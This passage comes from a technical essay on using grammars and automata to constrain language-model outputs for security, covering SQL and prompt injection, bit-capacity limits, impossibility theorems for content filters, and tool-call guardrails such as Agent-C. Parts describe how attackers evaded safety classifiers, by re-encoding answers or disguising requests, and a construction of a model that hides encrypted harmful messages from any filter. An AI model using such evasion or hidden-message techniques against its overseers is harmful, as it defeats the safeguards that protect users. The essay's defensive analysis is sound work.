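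2. By the second rule, starting in Clear, `send` leads back to Clear, the inner Task leads to Read, and the last `read` leads back to Read. This is the result that step 1 already gave.
3. Starting in Read or Bad, the second rule again leads only to Bad, so nothing new appears and the algorithm stops.

A Task that starts in Clear can therefore only end in Read. This calculation proves that none of the infinitely many plans in the language sends anything after reading a file.

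Now suppose the developer adds the rule Task → Task Task, so that the assistant can do two tasks in a row. The first Task leads from Clear to Read and the second from Read to Bad, so the new rule leads from Clear to Bad. The algorithm has found a violation, and tracing back through the rules gives an example, `send read send read`. Each task obeys the policy when it runs alone, so a developer who tested them separately would have missed the problem.

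The operator can reject the new grammar or use only the part of it that obeys the policy. The Bar-Hillel construction produces a context-free grammar for that part, and here that grammar generates exactly the plans the developer's first version allowed. All of this happens before the model generates any output, though the resulting grammar may be larger and slower to parse.

The proof covers only the actions named `send` and `read`. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the policy must cover every one. For example, a tool that fetches web pages also sends information, because the address it requests can contain the text of a private file.

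### Policies that both need a stack

The method fails if the policy and the grammar both need a stack. Suppose a program may acquire each of two resources, A and B, many times. One policy requires every acquisition of A to have a later release, ignoring B, and the other requires the same for B, ignoring A. Each policy is context-free. Together they allow the sequence "acquire A, acquire B, release A, release B", in which the two pairs overlap. A parser with one stack has B on top when it has to match A, and no context-free grammar generates exactly the sequences that satisfy both policies.

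To enforce two policies, an engine could compute a mask for each and permit only the tokens that both masks allow. If it also permits the end signal only when both masks do, any finished output satisfies both policies. However, the model can get stuck. Suppose one policy allows `pay A now` and `pay B later`, and the other allows `pay A later` and `pay B now`. After `pay A`, the first policy requires `now` and the second requires `later`, so no continuation satisfies both.

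No engine can avoid such dead ends for every pair of context-free policies without sometimes forbidding valid outputs. Even before the first token, it would have to determine whether any string satisfies both policies, and no algorithm can decide this for all pairs of context-free grammars. Schneider's halting monitors avoid this difficulty because several can run side by side, and the system stops as soon as one detects a violation. A decoder, however, is expected to deliver a finished output. If the application discards stuck outputs, a dead end leaves the user without an answer but violates neither policy.

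An operator with a context-free policy also cannot always check a customer's grammar in advance, because no algorithm can decide, for every two context-free grammars, whether the first generates only strings that the second allows. Basin and colleagues found that no algorithm can always determine whether a halting monitor can enforce a policy given as a pushdown automaton. An algorithm exists for policies given as finite automata, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so all known algorithms can take exponential time in the worst case.

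It is therefore better to write security policies as finite automata where possible and leave unlimited nesting to the format grammar. Regular policies can be combined freely, since one automaton can track several at once with a state for each combination of their states. Together, the Send policy and the limit on total payments need at most 2 × 501 = 1,002 states, not counting those used to read digits. A policy that needs nesting can often be made regular by limiting the depth, as in the lock example.

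### Injection as a change of structure

Most of these policies restrict which actions a model may take. A grammar can also keep data separate from commands without representing what the data means.

Web applications often build database queries by inserting a user's input into fixed text. In *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), Su and Wassermann give the example of a shop's page that looks up a customer's stored credit cards. The query ends with `cardtype=` followed by the user's input. If the user enters `2`, the query finds that customer's cards of type 2. If the user enters `2 OR 1=1`, the condition is always true and the database returns every card number in the table. This is a command injection attack, in which input that should be data becomes part of the command.

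Su and Wassermann define injection attacks using the query's parse tree, which shows which grammar rule produced each piece of the text. An input is acceptable if some node of the tree covers exactly that input and the node's symbol is on a list the programmer permits. The input `2` is a complete number, so it has its own node. No node covers exactly `2 OR 1=1`, because the `2` belongs to the comparison `cardtype=2`, which starts outside the input. A query that parses but contains an unacceptable input is an attack.

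Their tool, SQLCheck, implements this definition as a membership check. It puts markers around each input and adds rules to the SQL grammar that allow the markers only around a complete unit of a permitted type. If the marked query does not parse, the tool blocks it. In tests on real web applications, SQLCheck made no errors on lists of attacks and legitimate inputs, and took about 3 milliseconds per query.

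A mask can prevent the same attacks during generation. The grammar contains the fixed part of the query as literal text and lets the model write only a number after `cardtype=`, so the model cannot write `2 OR 1=1`, even if a malicious prompt tells it to. This works only if the grammar fixes the rest of the query. A grammar that accepts any valid SQL also accepts `OR 1=1`, because it specifies no intended structure for that condition to change.

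Ray and Ligatti criticise this definition in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012) because it misses some attacks that leave the query's structure intact. If a query ends with `pin=` and the user enters `exit()`, the input is a complete function call with its own node in the parse tree, so SQLCheck accepts it unless the programmer has excluded function calls. The definition also flags harmless input. If an application joins a file name and an extension from two separate inputs, neither input is a complete string in the query, so both count as attacks.

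Ray and Ligatti propose that an injection occurs when any part of an input ends up outside a fully evaluated value, such as a number or a string. By their definition, `exit()` is an attack because the database must still run it, while the two parts of the file name are harmless. A mask can satisfy both definitions by allowing only numbers and properly quoted strings in the places the model fills. The rule for strings must require any quotation mark in the text to be doubled, so that a name like O'Brian cannot end the string early.

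Both definitions concern only the structure of the command. A valid number can still belong to the wrong customer, and a quoted string can contain anything. If another language model later reads that string, the quotation marks may not protect it from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text, such as an email or a web page, and the model reading it follows them. The quotation marks may fail because ordinary language has no parse tree that separates instructions from information.

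### Counting the permitted outputs

A grammar can reduce this risk by limiting how much information an output can carry. If the grammar permits only N different outputs, one output can convey at most log₂ N bits, regardless of the information available to the model or an attacker's input. The table gives some examples.

| Permitted output | Number of outputs | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed text | 1 | 0 |
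| `true` or `false` | 2 | 1 |
| One of 8 approved recipients | 8 | 3 |
| A whole amount from 0 to 500 | 501 | just under 9 |
| One such recipient and one such amount | 4,008 | just under 12 |
| 100 characters, each from a set of 95 | 95¹⁰⁰ | about 657 |

The limit restricts both how much of a secret a model can reveal and how much influence an untrusted text can have on whatever receives the output. Only the first row fully meets the policy on secrets, because a fixed text cannot depend on a secret. Schneider notes that monitors meant to stop information flow enforce a stricter policy, which implies that the flow does not occur.

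*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses this limit to handle untrusted text. A separate model reads the text and answers a question about it, and constrained decoding forces the answer into a format chosen in advance. The system ranks formats by how much information they can hold, from Booleans to short lists of options to free text. A policy may then let a Boolean derived from an untrusted email affect an important action, since the email's influence is limited to one bit.

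*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) also separates the model that reads untrusted content from the one that can act. It lets numbers and choices from fixed lists pass between them, but not free text, on the grounds that a number can't contain an injected command. Counting the possible outputs is a stricter standard, because numbers can encode text. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number can encode eight characters, and an unlimited whole number could encode an entire message. The type restriction therefore relies partly on the receiving model not decoding numbers as text. The paper limits the length of lists to prevent such attacks.

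*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) requires a minimum and maximum for every number, which makes it possible to calculate the limit for whole numbers. When a question needs a free-text answer, such as a contributor's full name, the user sees the question, the untrusted content and the proposed answer, and must approve the answer before the main agent receives it.

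An engineer can often calculate a limit on the number of possible outputs directly from a grammar. If the grammar has finitely many parses, the number of parses is an upper bound, even if the grammar is ambiguous, because every output has at least one parse. A grammar with infinitely many outputs has no such limit unless the application also restricts their length.

The bound applies to each output separately, so a model can reveal more information over several outputs. A model that answers 256 yes-or-no questions could reveal a 256-bit encryption key. The application therefore has to limit the number of outputs too. The bound also leaves out anything an observer can learn from timing, such as how long the model took to answer.

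Even a few bits can do great damage. If a payment system acts on an `approved` field, an attacker needs to control only one bit to get a fraudulent payment through. The capacity limit prevents an attacker from using untrusted text to specify a new payee or pass on a list of instructions, but the application must still be safe with every output that the grammar allows.

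## Whether a grammar can separate harmful from harmless content

The policies in the previous section restrict names, amounts and actions, which appear in the output as particular strings. People often also want a safety filter to stop a model from giving harmful information or writing harmful programs while letting everything else through, which is harder. There is a strong argument that no grammar can do this for open-ended text, but each step has exceptions, and grammars are most useful where those exceptions apply.

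### What a free-text field admits

Suppose a shop has a model answer customers' emails. The shop requires JSON with two fields, a flag for urgent cases and the text of the reply. A grammar for this schema needs only a few rules:

- Output → `{"urgent":` Flag `,"reply":"` Text `"}`
- Flag → `true` and Flag → `false`
- Text → Character Text and Text → ε
- Character → any character or escape code that JSON allows in a string

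*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) allows every Unicode character in a string, though quotation marks, backslashes and 32 control characters, such as line breaks, must appear as escape codes. Any text can therefore go in the `reply` field once those characters are escaped. The output is then in L(G), and the software that reads it recovers the original text exactly. The grammar guarantees the brackets, the field names and the flag, but it does not restrict what the reply conveys.

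The mask has the same problem. The parser stays in the same state while the model writes the reply, except partway through an escape code, so the mask permits the same tokens after an insult as after a greeting.

The shop could limit the field to 20 characters, but this would exclude most useful replies as well as most dangerous instructions. It could also ban certain phrases. Amer and colleagues point out that a filter can enforce a ban on any regular set of phrases exactly, and the intersection method from the section on CYK can build such a ban into a grammar.

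To ban even a single word, a grammar must account for every way of encoding it. JSON lets a writer replace any letter with a six-character code, so `cat` can also appear as `\u0063at`. Each of the three letters can take either form, so there are eight spellings that the receiving software reads as the same word. A grammar can ban all eight, or it can forbid unnecessary escape codes and ban only the plain spelling. A ban on harmful content would need a precise description of every harmful text, including synonyms, hints and translations, which are much harder to list than spellings.

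### The same text for different readers

A grammar permits or forbids a string regardless of who reads it, but whether the string is harmful often depends on the reader. For example, "Take two tablets every four hours" may be good advice for an adult but dangerous for a small child.

Security work has the same difficulty. Professionals who test a company's defences break into systems much as criminals do, and Anthropic explains that the difference is who does the work and with what authorisation. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for harmful requests, makes a similar point about whole topics.

 

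Text about violence, self-harm or cyber abuse can be legitimate or harmful, so *HaloGuard 1.0* specifies what to preserve in each category, such as journalism and support for victims, as well as what to block.

If a text helps one reader and harms another, any single grammar gets one of the two cases wrong. The application could use a different grammar for each reader, as it could build a new grammar for each payee in the previous section. Verified security testers, for example, might get a grammar that accepts more text. This can work, but the application has to establish who the reader is, and the grammar only enforces the result.

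A stricter approach is to forbid anything that could harm someone in some context. Anthropic did roughly this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, using classifiers that diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model. In August, a more precise classifier cut these diversions by about 85%, according to Anthropic, though professional biology research remained blocked. The broad block had therefore mostly caught questions that Anthropic was willing to let the model answer.

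A filter also needs access to the user's request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past a classifier that read only the model's answers by having the model write in terms that made sense only alongside the request. They compared a system that judged requests and answers separately with one that judged each answer together with its request. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the first system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the second. The second rate is about half the first, but with only two vulnerabilities found in the second system, the difference could be due to chance. A grammar that describes only the output has the same weakness as the answer-only classifier.

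### What a program will do

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, also limits what a filter can determine about program code, even though what a program does on a given input doesn't depend on the reader's intentions. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its author wrote it, and nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide a nontrivial semantic property correctly for every program.

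Rice's original theorem concerns the results that programs return. Since a program can delete a file and then run forever without returning anything, Amer and colleagues prove a version for the actions that a program performs. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no algorithm can do this for every program. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for file deletion. They could take any program M and write a new one with two steps:

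1. Simulate M without carrying out any of its actions.
2. If the simulation ends, delete a file.

The new program deletes a file exactly when M stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

No context-free grammar generates exactly the programs in a general-purpose language that never delete a file, because CYK or Earley's algorithm could then decide whether a given program ever deletes one, which no algorithm can do. More powerful kinds of grammar would not help. A computer can use any grammar to list the strings it generates, but Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can list exactly the programs that never perform a given harmful action. Any grammar that generates only harmless programs must therefore leave out infinitely many harmless ones.

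A perfect filter does exist if a model's output has a length limit, because only finitely many outputs are then possible and a table could list the right answer for each. Amer and colleagues accept this, but they prove that no algorithm can produce the right table for every length limit. The table would also be impossibly large, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁸⁸ sequences of 500 tokens.

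Undecidability is also a worst-case result, and it sets no minimum on how often a filter makes mistakes in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show this with a filter that permits only the harmless outputs in a finite set covering 99.9% of ordinary use. The filter never passes a harmful output, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one output in 1,000. This works for any policy, provided that someone can judge every output in the set. That might be practical for a form letter, but it isn't for open-ended text, because long answers rarely recur word for word and the set would be enormous.

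A conservative filter can reject whatever it cannot verify, and a grammar can make programs easier to verify by leaving out parts of the programming language. If the grammar allows loops such as "repeat 10 times", but no open-ended loops and no functions that call themselves, every program stops within a number of steps that a checker can calculate from the program's text. The checker can then run the program on a given input in isolation and see what it does. However, these restrictions also prevent the model from writing some useful programs. Amer and colleagues add that blocking too much can itself be dangerous. They have not observed this, but they suggest that a security tool might reject an unfamiliar approach that would have exposed a vulnerability.

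Controlling a program's actions is often easier than predicting them. A monitor like those in the previous section can refuse each deletion when the program attempts it. This does not help when the text itself is harmful, such as a file of instructions that a person later reads and follows.

### Meaning that survives re-encoding

Because real outputs have limited length, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, looked for an impossibility result that would still apply to them. They distinguish semantic censorship, which judges what a text means, from syntactic censorship, which judges the string itself. Their theorem concerns semantic censorship and makes three assumptions:

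- If a text is forbidden, any re-encoding of it is also forbidden when the reader can reverse the re-encoding and recover the text.
- The model can apply any reversible re-encoding that a user describes.
- The reader may know any decoding, and the filter cannot find out which.

Under these assumptions, the set of permitted outputs is either empty or contains every string up to the length limit.

Suppose some string *s* is permitted and some string *h* is forbidden. Consider the re-encoding that swaps *s* and *h* and leaves every other string unchanged. A model that applies it to *h* writes *s*, and a reader who knows about the swap recovers *h*. By the first assumption, *s* must then be forbidden, which contradicts the supposition that it is permitted. Glukhov and colleagues apply the same idea to sets of strings in their proof.

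Amer and colleagues explain that this result is compatible with the perfect table for bounded outputs because the two results concern different kinds of policy. Their theorem starts from a fixed set of forbidden strings, which a table can always describe if the set is finite. For Glukhov and colleagues, whether a string is forbidden depends on what the reader can decode. No fixed set of forbidden strings meets their requirement unless it contains every string or none, so there is no other policy for a table to record.

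The most serious objection is that the reader must already have *h* to define the swap, and so learns nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually don't know the answer in advance and would need a general method such as encryption. Encrypted text normally looks like random characters, which a conservative filter can reject.

The theorem also assumes a very capable model. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that models often made arithmetic mistakes, though tools such as code interpreters could make up for this. Cunningham and colleagues measured how disguising requests and answers affected the accuracy of Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025. On a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method of disguise and to 32% with another. The difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less, and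 more capable models may lose less accuracy.

Finally, the theorem applies only to a user who wants the forbidden text and knows how to decode it, not to an unsuspecting customer or a payment program that interprets its input in one fixed way. A grammar is therefore much better suited to protecting a program from a model's output than to keeping information from a determined user.

### Lists of approved outputs

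An application can avoid most of these problems by permitting only a short list of approved outputs. Glukhov and colleagues describe an email assistant whose model chooses among approved templates such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [Date]". The placeholders refer to data that the system stores separately. A developer can check every template and test its effect on any program that receives it. An encrypted message is extremely unlikely to match one of the templates by chance.

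A grammar can enforce such a list exactly. A user could still extract information bit by bit over many requests, and a placeholder that the model fills with free text can let harmful content through.

The main drawback is that the model can no longer give an answer that nobody anticipated. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a lookup table could replace the model if the application also limits the inputs to a fixed list and always produces the same output for the same input. This may work well for sorting emails, but not for a general assistant.

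### Filters with limited computing time

Two of the objections above leave room for a good filter, since bounded outputs always have a perfect one in principle and encrypted text usually looks suspicious. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show that neither fact makes filtering work in every case.

Ball and colleagues construct a model that uses an encrypted message in place of the random numbers that normally choose its tokens. A well-encrypted message is indistinguishable from random numbers, so the text looks like the model's ordinary output. In principle, someone who knows how the model assigns probabilities can recover the encrypted message from the text and decrypt it.

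The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, a form of encryption that is quick to create but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to open, even with many computers working in parallel. Assuming that such puzzles exist, Ball and colleagues prove that for every model there is a second model, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful by some measure but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. They prove a similar result for filters that check prompts and run much faster than the model.

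This result means that if the first model's outputs fit a grammar, the second model's outputs must almost always fit it too, because otherwise a membership check would distinguish the two models. However, the method needs many possible outputs, because a model that can only choose between `true` and `false` has almost no randomness in which to hide a message.

The theorem proves that such models can exist but does not show that anyone has built one by accident. Ball and colleagues concede that their models are contrived, and their measure of harm depends on a message that only a very long computation can reveal. They respond that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones, as in 2016, when an attacker stole over $60 million through a flaw in an Ethereum contract that had once seemed only theoretical. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot ensure its safety and that the model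 itself needs good judgment. Their proof does not cover filters that inspect a model's internal computations, such as those in Cunningham and colleagues' latest system.

### Blocklists, allowlists and classifiers

Developers choose between filters that each fail in a different way. A blocklist forbids particular words or phrases, an allowlist permits only approved outputs, and a learned classifier, trained on examples, estimates whether a text is harmful.

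| Filter | Guarantee | Harm it can miss | Harmless text it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Listed strings never appear | Paraphrases, misspellings, translations and codes | Innocent uses of a listed word |
| Allowlist | Only approved outputs appear | An approved output in the wrong context | Anything that nobody approved |
| Learned classifier | None for a single output | Disguises and topics that it handles badly | Text that resembles harmful text |

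A grammar can implement a blocklist or an allowlist exactly, but only the classifier can respond to paraphrase and context. Developers have to measure how well it does so.

In recent measurements by Cunningham and colleagues, the final system they tested flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system, and none found a single method that got answers to all eight dangerous test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

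Such tests cannot prove that there is no way around the safeguards. Testers in the bounty programme also found no fully successful method against an intermediate version of the system, but outside experts later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such attacks.

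A low average error rate can also be misleading, because attackers do not choose their requests at random. Amer and colleagues calculate the minimum expected loss per request by multiplying the share of requests that come from attackers, the chance that an attacker succeeds, and the least damage a success does. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker and one attack in 100 succeeds, a service with 10 million requests a day would let through about ten harmful outputs daily, however well it handled other users' requests. Amer and colleagues recommend specifying an acceptable error rate for a particular kind of use and attacker, rather than promising that harmful output will never appear.

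A grammar can reduce the amount of text a classifier has to check by restricting fields to short lists of allowed values. In the shop's schema, the grammar guarantees that the `urgent` field contains `true` or `false`, so the classifier only has to check the reply, which it can process together with the customer's email.

### When two programs read the same text differently

The gap between form and meaning can cause trouble even when nobody disagrees about what is harmful. Suppose one program checks a payment request and another carries it out. Both receive this output:

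`{"amount": 5, "amount": 5000}`

The text is grammatical JSON. The standard recommends that names within an object be unique but does not require it, and Bray warns that software behaves unpredictably when it receives duplicates. Many programs keep only the last value, while others report an error or return both. If the checker used the first value and the payment program used the last, the checker would approve a payment of 5 and the program would send 5,000.

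Large numbers cause a less obvious version of the problem. Many programs store numbers in a 64-bit format that can't represent every whole number above about 9 quadrillion. A program using this format reads the account number 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992. A checker that stores whole numbers exactly could approve the first account, and the payment program could then pay the second.

Security researchers call such disagreements parser differentials. Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, describe one in Android, where one program verified an app's files and another extracted them. The verifier misread large values of a length field as negative numbers, so it looked for the data in the wrong place. An attacker could give it harmless data to verify while the other program extracted something malicious. In another case, two programs in Apple's iOS read the same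 list of an app's permissions but treated a comment in it as ending at different points.

Language-theoretic security studies these problems by treating all valid input to a program as a formal language. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued that programs can exchange data securely only if they interpret it in the same way. They recommended formats no more complex than a deterministic context-free language, because an algorithm can then decide whether two grammars generate the same strings. They considered JSON close to ideal for exchanging nested data.

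The payment example shows that a simple format is not enough, because two programs can accept the same strings and still extract different values from them. Ali and Smith also found cases where both programs accepted text that was invalid under the official grammar. Checking the text against that grammar would have blocked it before either program read it.

A grammar can do more here than against harmful ideas because the dangerous strings have a recognisable form. No context-free grammar can require all the names in an object to be different if the names can have any length. A grammar for a particular schema can avoid this problem by fixing the field names and their order, so that each appears once. It can also forbid unnecessary escape codes and limit whole numbers to 15 digits, which the common 64-bit floating-point format represents exactly. The application can remove the remaining risk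 by parsing the output once and giving the same parsed values to the checker and the payment program.

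## Adding state and program analysis to constrain tool calls, plans and code

A grammar can fix the field names and number format of a payment order, but it doesn't track whether the customer has proved their identity, whether a robot's hand is empty, or whether a variable might be zero. Several recent systems keep the prefix check but add this kind of information to the definition of acceptable output.

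### Tool calls and the record of earlier calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which controls the order of an agent's tool calls and the values in them. A developer writes the policy in a small language built on five kinds of rule:

- Before(A, B): every call to A needs an earlier call to B.
- After(A, B): every call to A needs a later call to B.
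- Seq(A, B): the session contains a call to A and, later, a call to B.
- Forall(A): every call to A meets some condition.
- Exists(A): at least one call to A meets some condition.

The conditions can compare call arguments, the outputs of earlier calls, and facts from the application's database, such as who placed an order. Because the rules can compare names of any length, they can express constraints that a context-free grammar cannot.

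Agent-C keeps a record of every call, including its arguments, its output and the relevant database facts at the time. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the record, translates the record and the policy into one logical formula, and passes the formula to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The unknown values are the calls that might still follow. If Z3 finds a solution, the session can still satisfy the policy, so the call may run. This is the prefix check with tool calls in place of characters. As with the rule about the end signal, a session may end normally only if its record already satisfies the policy.

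In one test, a customer named Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera and gives her order number. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the user before doing anything else. The formal version is a Before rule. Every call to `get_order_details` needs an earlier call to `find_user_id_by_email` that found a user, the order must exist, and that user must own it. Agent-C would apply the rule as follows:

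1. The model immediately proposes `get_order_details`. The record is empty, and no future call can supply an earlier one, so the formula has no solution. Agent-C discards the call before it runs.
2. The model asks Li for her email address and proposes `find_user_id_by_email`. The rule does not restrict this tool, so the call runs, and Li's user ID enters the record.
3. The model proposes `get_order_details` again. Agent-C looks up the owner of the order, finds the same user ID and allows the call.

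Kamath and colleagues ran the same test with DynaGuard, a guardrail in which a second language model judges each step against a policy written in English. The agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without first identifying the customer.

After a rejection, Agent-C makes the model try again. With an open model, it can discard just the last argument or the function name, using a grammar for tool calls to find where each begins. With commercial models, whose token probabilities are not fully available, it has to request a whole new call. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed 42% of ordinary retail tasks when Agent-C discarded only part of a call, against 37% when it requested a whole new one, and used 40% fewer output tokens.

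Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 finds a solution, so it also rejects a call when the query exceeds the two-minute limit. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C records an error in place of the call. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends normally satisfies the policy, assuming that no other process changes the database between the check and the call.

Agent-C gives weaker guarantees for rules about future actions. Under After(open, close), the model may always open a file, because it could still close the file later. If the model then stops, Agent-C marks the session as ended in error, but the file stays open. The earlier market example had the same problem, since an action that takes effect immediately cannot be delayed until its counterpart occurs.

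The evaluation used τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. To each group, Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as another person's order details. Conformance is the share of sessions that followed the policy. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed while following the policy, and harm is the share of adversarial tasks in which the customer got what they wanted.

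| Model | Agent-C | Conformance, all 199 tasks | Utility, retail | Utility, airline | Harm, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | 77.4% | 76.5% | 42.0% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 100% | 80.5% | 43.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | no | 83.7% | 71.0% | 38.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 100% | 73.6% | 42.8% | 0% |

Both models now have more capable successors, so their figures without Agent-C are out of date. The averages also combine very different results. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of ordinary retail sessions but only 24% of adversarial ones.

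The 100% figure should hold for any model, because Agent-C blocks every call that breaks the formal policy. This result shows that the software works as designed, but it measures conformance to the policy the researchers wrote, which is narrower than safety for customers. Part of the gain in utility also follows from how utility is defined, since a session that breaks the policy counts as a failure even if the customer gets what they asked for.

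On ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, Agent-C achieved 100% conformance and 53% utility. A rule-based system called AgentSpec achieved 84% conformance and 37% utility, while DynaGuard achieved 77% and 10%. Without a guardrail, conformance was 38% and utility was 26%. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C, at 39% against 36%. With the same model, Agent-C raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

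### Robot plans and the state of the world

A robot's plan can be well formed and still impossible to carry out. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose plan for loading a dishwasher includes inserting a plate while the door is closed.

Their system uses two finite automata. One reads tokens and enforces the format, including the names of actions, the number of arguments and the JSON punctuation. The other reads whole actions, such as OPEN(dishwasher), and its states record facts about the world, such as which doors are open and what the robot is holding. It moves one step each time the model's tokens complete an action. It allows PUTIN only when the robot is holding an object and the container is open, so in the dishwasher example the model has to open the door before it can use PUTIN.

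A single automaton that tracked both the output format and the world state would need a state for every combination of the two. For a typical task, that comes to 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory, while two separate automata need 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes. The separate automata enforce the same constraints, because whether an action is possible depends on the earlier actions and not on how the model spelled them in JSON. However, every sequence of actions must have exactly one permitted spelling in tokens.

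The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 342 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated household. Meta-Ctrl also favours permitted tokens that are more likely to lead to a complete valid plan, so the table shows masking alone separately.

| Method | Plan reached the goal | Plan ran to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Model with a format mask | 1.4% | 97.3% |
| Model with a mask from both automata | 81.7% | 87.5% |
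| Search through the automaton, without a model | 83.8% | 93.1% |
| Meta-Ctrl | 90.4% | 97.7% |

With only a format mask, the model tended to choose the shortest well-formed plan, which ran without errors but achieved nothing. Much of the knowledge in the full system came from the written constraints. The second automaton encodes the goal of the task as well as the conditions for each action, so a simple search with no language model (fourth row) did almost as well as the full system.

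The benefit shrinks when the constraints are incomplete. In the VirtualHome benchmark, the prompts contained enough information to encode 82% of the conditions for actions, but in BEHAVIOR they contained enough for only 24%. Yidou-Weng and colleagues filled the gaps from a public catalogue of object types and five general rules. The share of BEHAVIOR plans that ran to the end rose from 16% to 89%, but the share that reached the goal rose only from 10% to 34%. Fixed assumptions about what each object can do also ruled out 17% of the benchmark's own correct plans.

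If no plan satisfies the constraints, Meta-Ctrl falls back to checking only the format. This is reasonable in a benchmark, where any plan is better than none. A safety filter should return no plan in this case, because otherwise a mistake in the constraints that rules out every plan would disable the protection.

The researchers also tested a real robot arm on three tasks, with 20 attempts at each. All 60 of Meta-Ctrl's plans were valid, compared with 3 of 60 for the unconstrained model. The arm completed 51 of the 60, and the rest failed because of vision or grasping problems. The automaton starts from the state the camera system reports, so the guarantee applies only to that reported state. If the camera system mistakes a closed container for an open one, Meta-Ctrl can approve a plan that fails.

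### Types in program code

For program code, the missing information includes which names the program has declared and the type of each one, meaning the kind of value it is, such as a number or a piece of text. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper from the diffusion work discussed earlier, examined TypeScript code from open models. Type errors caused 94% of the failures to compile, and syntax errors caused the other 6%.

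In one example, the model's output so far ends in `parseInt(num`. The variable `num` is a number, but `parseInt` needs a string. An ordinary type checker would report an error, even though the model may not have finished the expression. The table shows five ways to continue it.

| Continuation | Grammar alone | With types | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | rejects | rejects | a bracket is still open |
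| `ber` | accepts | rejects | the program has no variable `number` |
| `()` | accepts | rejects | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | accepts | rejects | the first argument is not text |
| `.toString()` | accepts | accepts | it turns the number into text |

CodeLlama 34B chose `, 10)` when only the grammar constrained it. With type constraints it chose `.toString()`, and the program compiled.

To find the valid continuations, the engine searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From the number type, `.toString` leads to a function that returns a string, and calling that function gives the string that `parseInt` needs, so `parseInt(num` is a completable prefix. Mündler and colleagues prove that their check is sound for a small typed language and extend the method to a large part of TypeScript.

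In tests on models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, the method more than halved compilation errors when the models wrote new code or translated it from another language. The number of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms on these tasks, but by 37% when the models repaired code that did not compile. A program with correct types avoids a common class of mistakes but can still delete the wrong file.

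### Conditions on whole programs

The type checker just described enforces a single property, and enforcing another would require a new engine. *ChopChop* lets a programmer supply the property separately. The programmer provides a grammar and one or more pruners, which are functions that remove unacceptable programs from a set. For each unfinished text, the software builds a description of every program the text could become, applies the pruners, and checks whether any program is left.

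Suppose the grammar allows sums of whole numbers, and the programmer requires every number to be odd and the total to be even. After `1+2`, another `+` is not allowed because it would end the second number at 2, which is even. Another `2` is allowed because the text could still become `1+221`. Infinitely many sums begin with `1+2`, so the software stores them as a finite structure that refers back to itself, much as the rule S → S S does.

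Type safety in TypeScript, like the policy on formal proofs discussed earlier, has a membership check but no exact prefix check. ChopChop never blocks a partial program that could still become well typed, but it sometimes allows one that can't. It checks the finished program before returning it, so any program it returns is still guaranteed to be well typed.

ChopChop can also restrict a model to programs equivalent to a given one. The researchers asked three models to reorganise short formulas without changing the results. They defined equivalence by a list of algebraic rules, such as *x* + *y* = *y* + *x*. Each model attempted ten tasks at five randomness settings, with markers around its code. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 50.

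| Model | No constraint | Grammar only | Equivalence enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0 | 1 | 45 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 13 | 23 | 41 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 13 | 15 | 38 |

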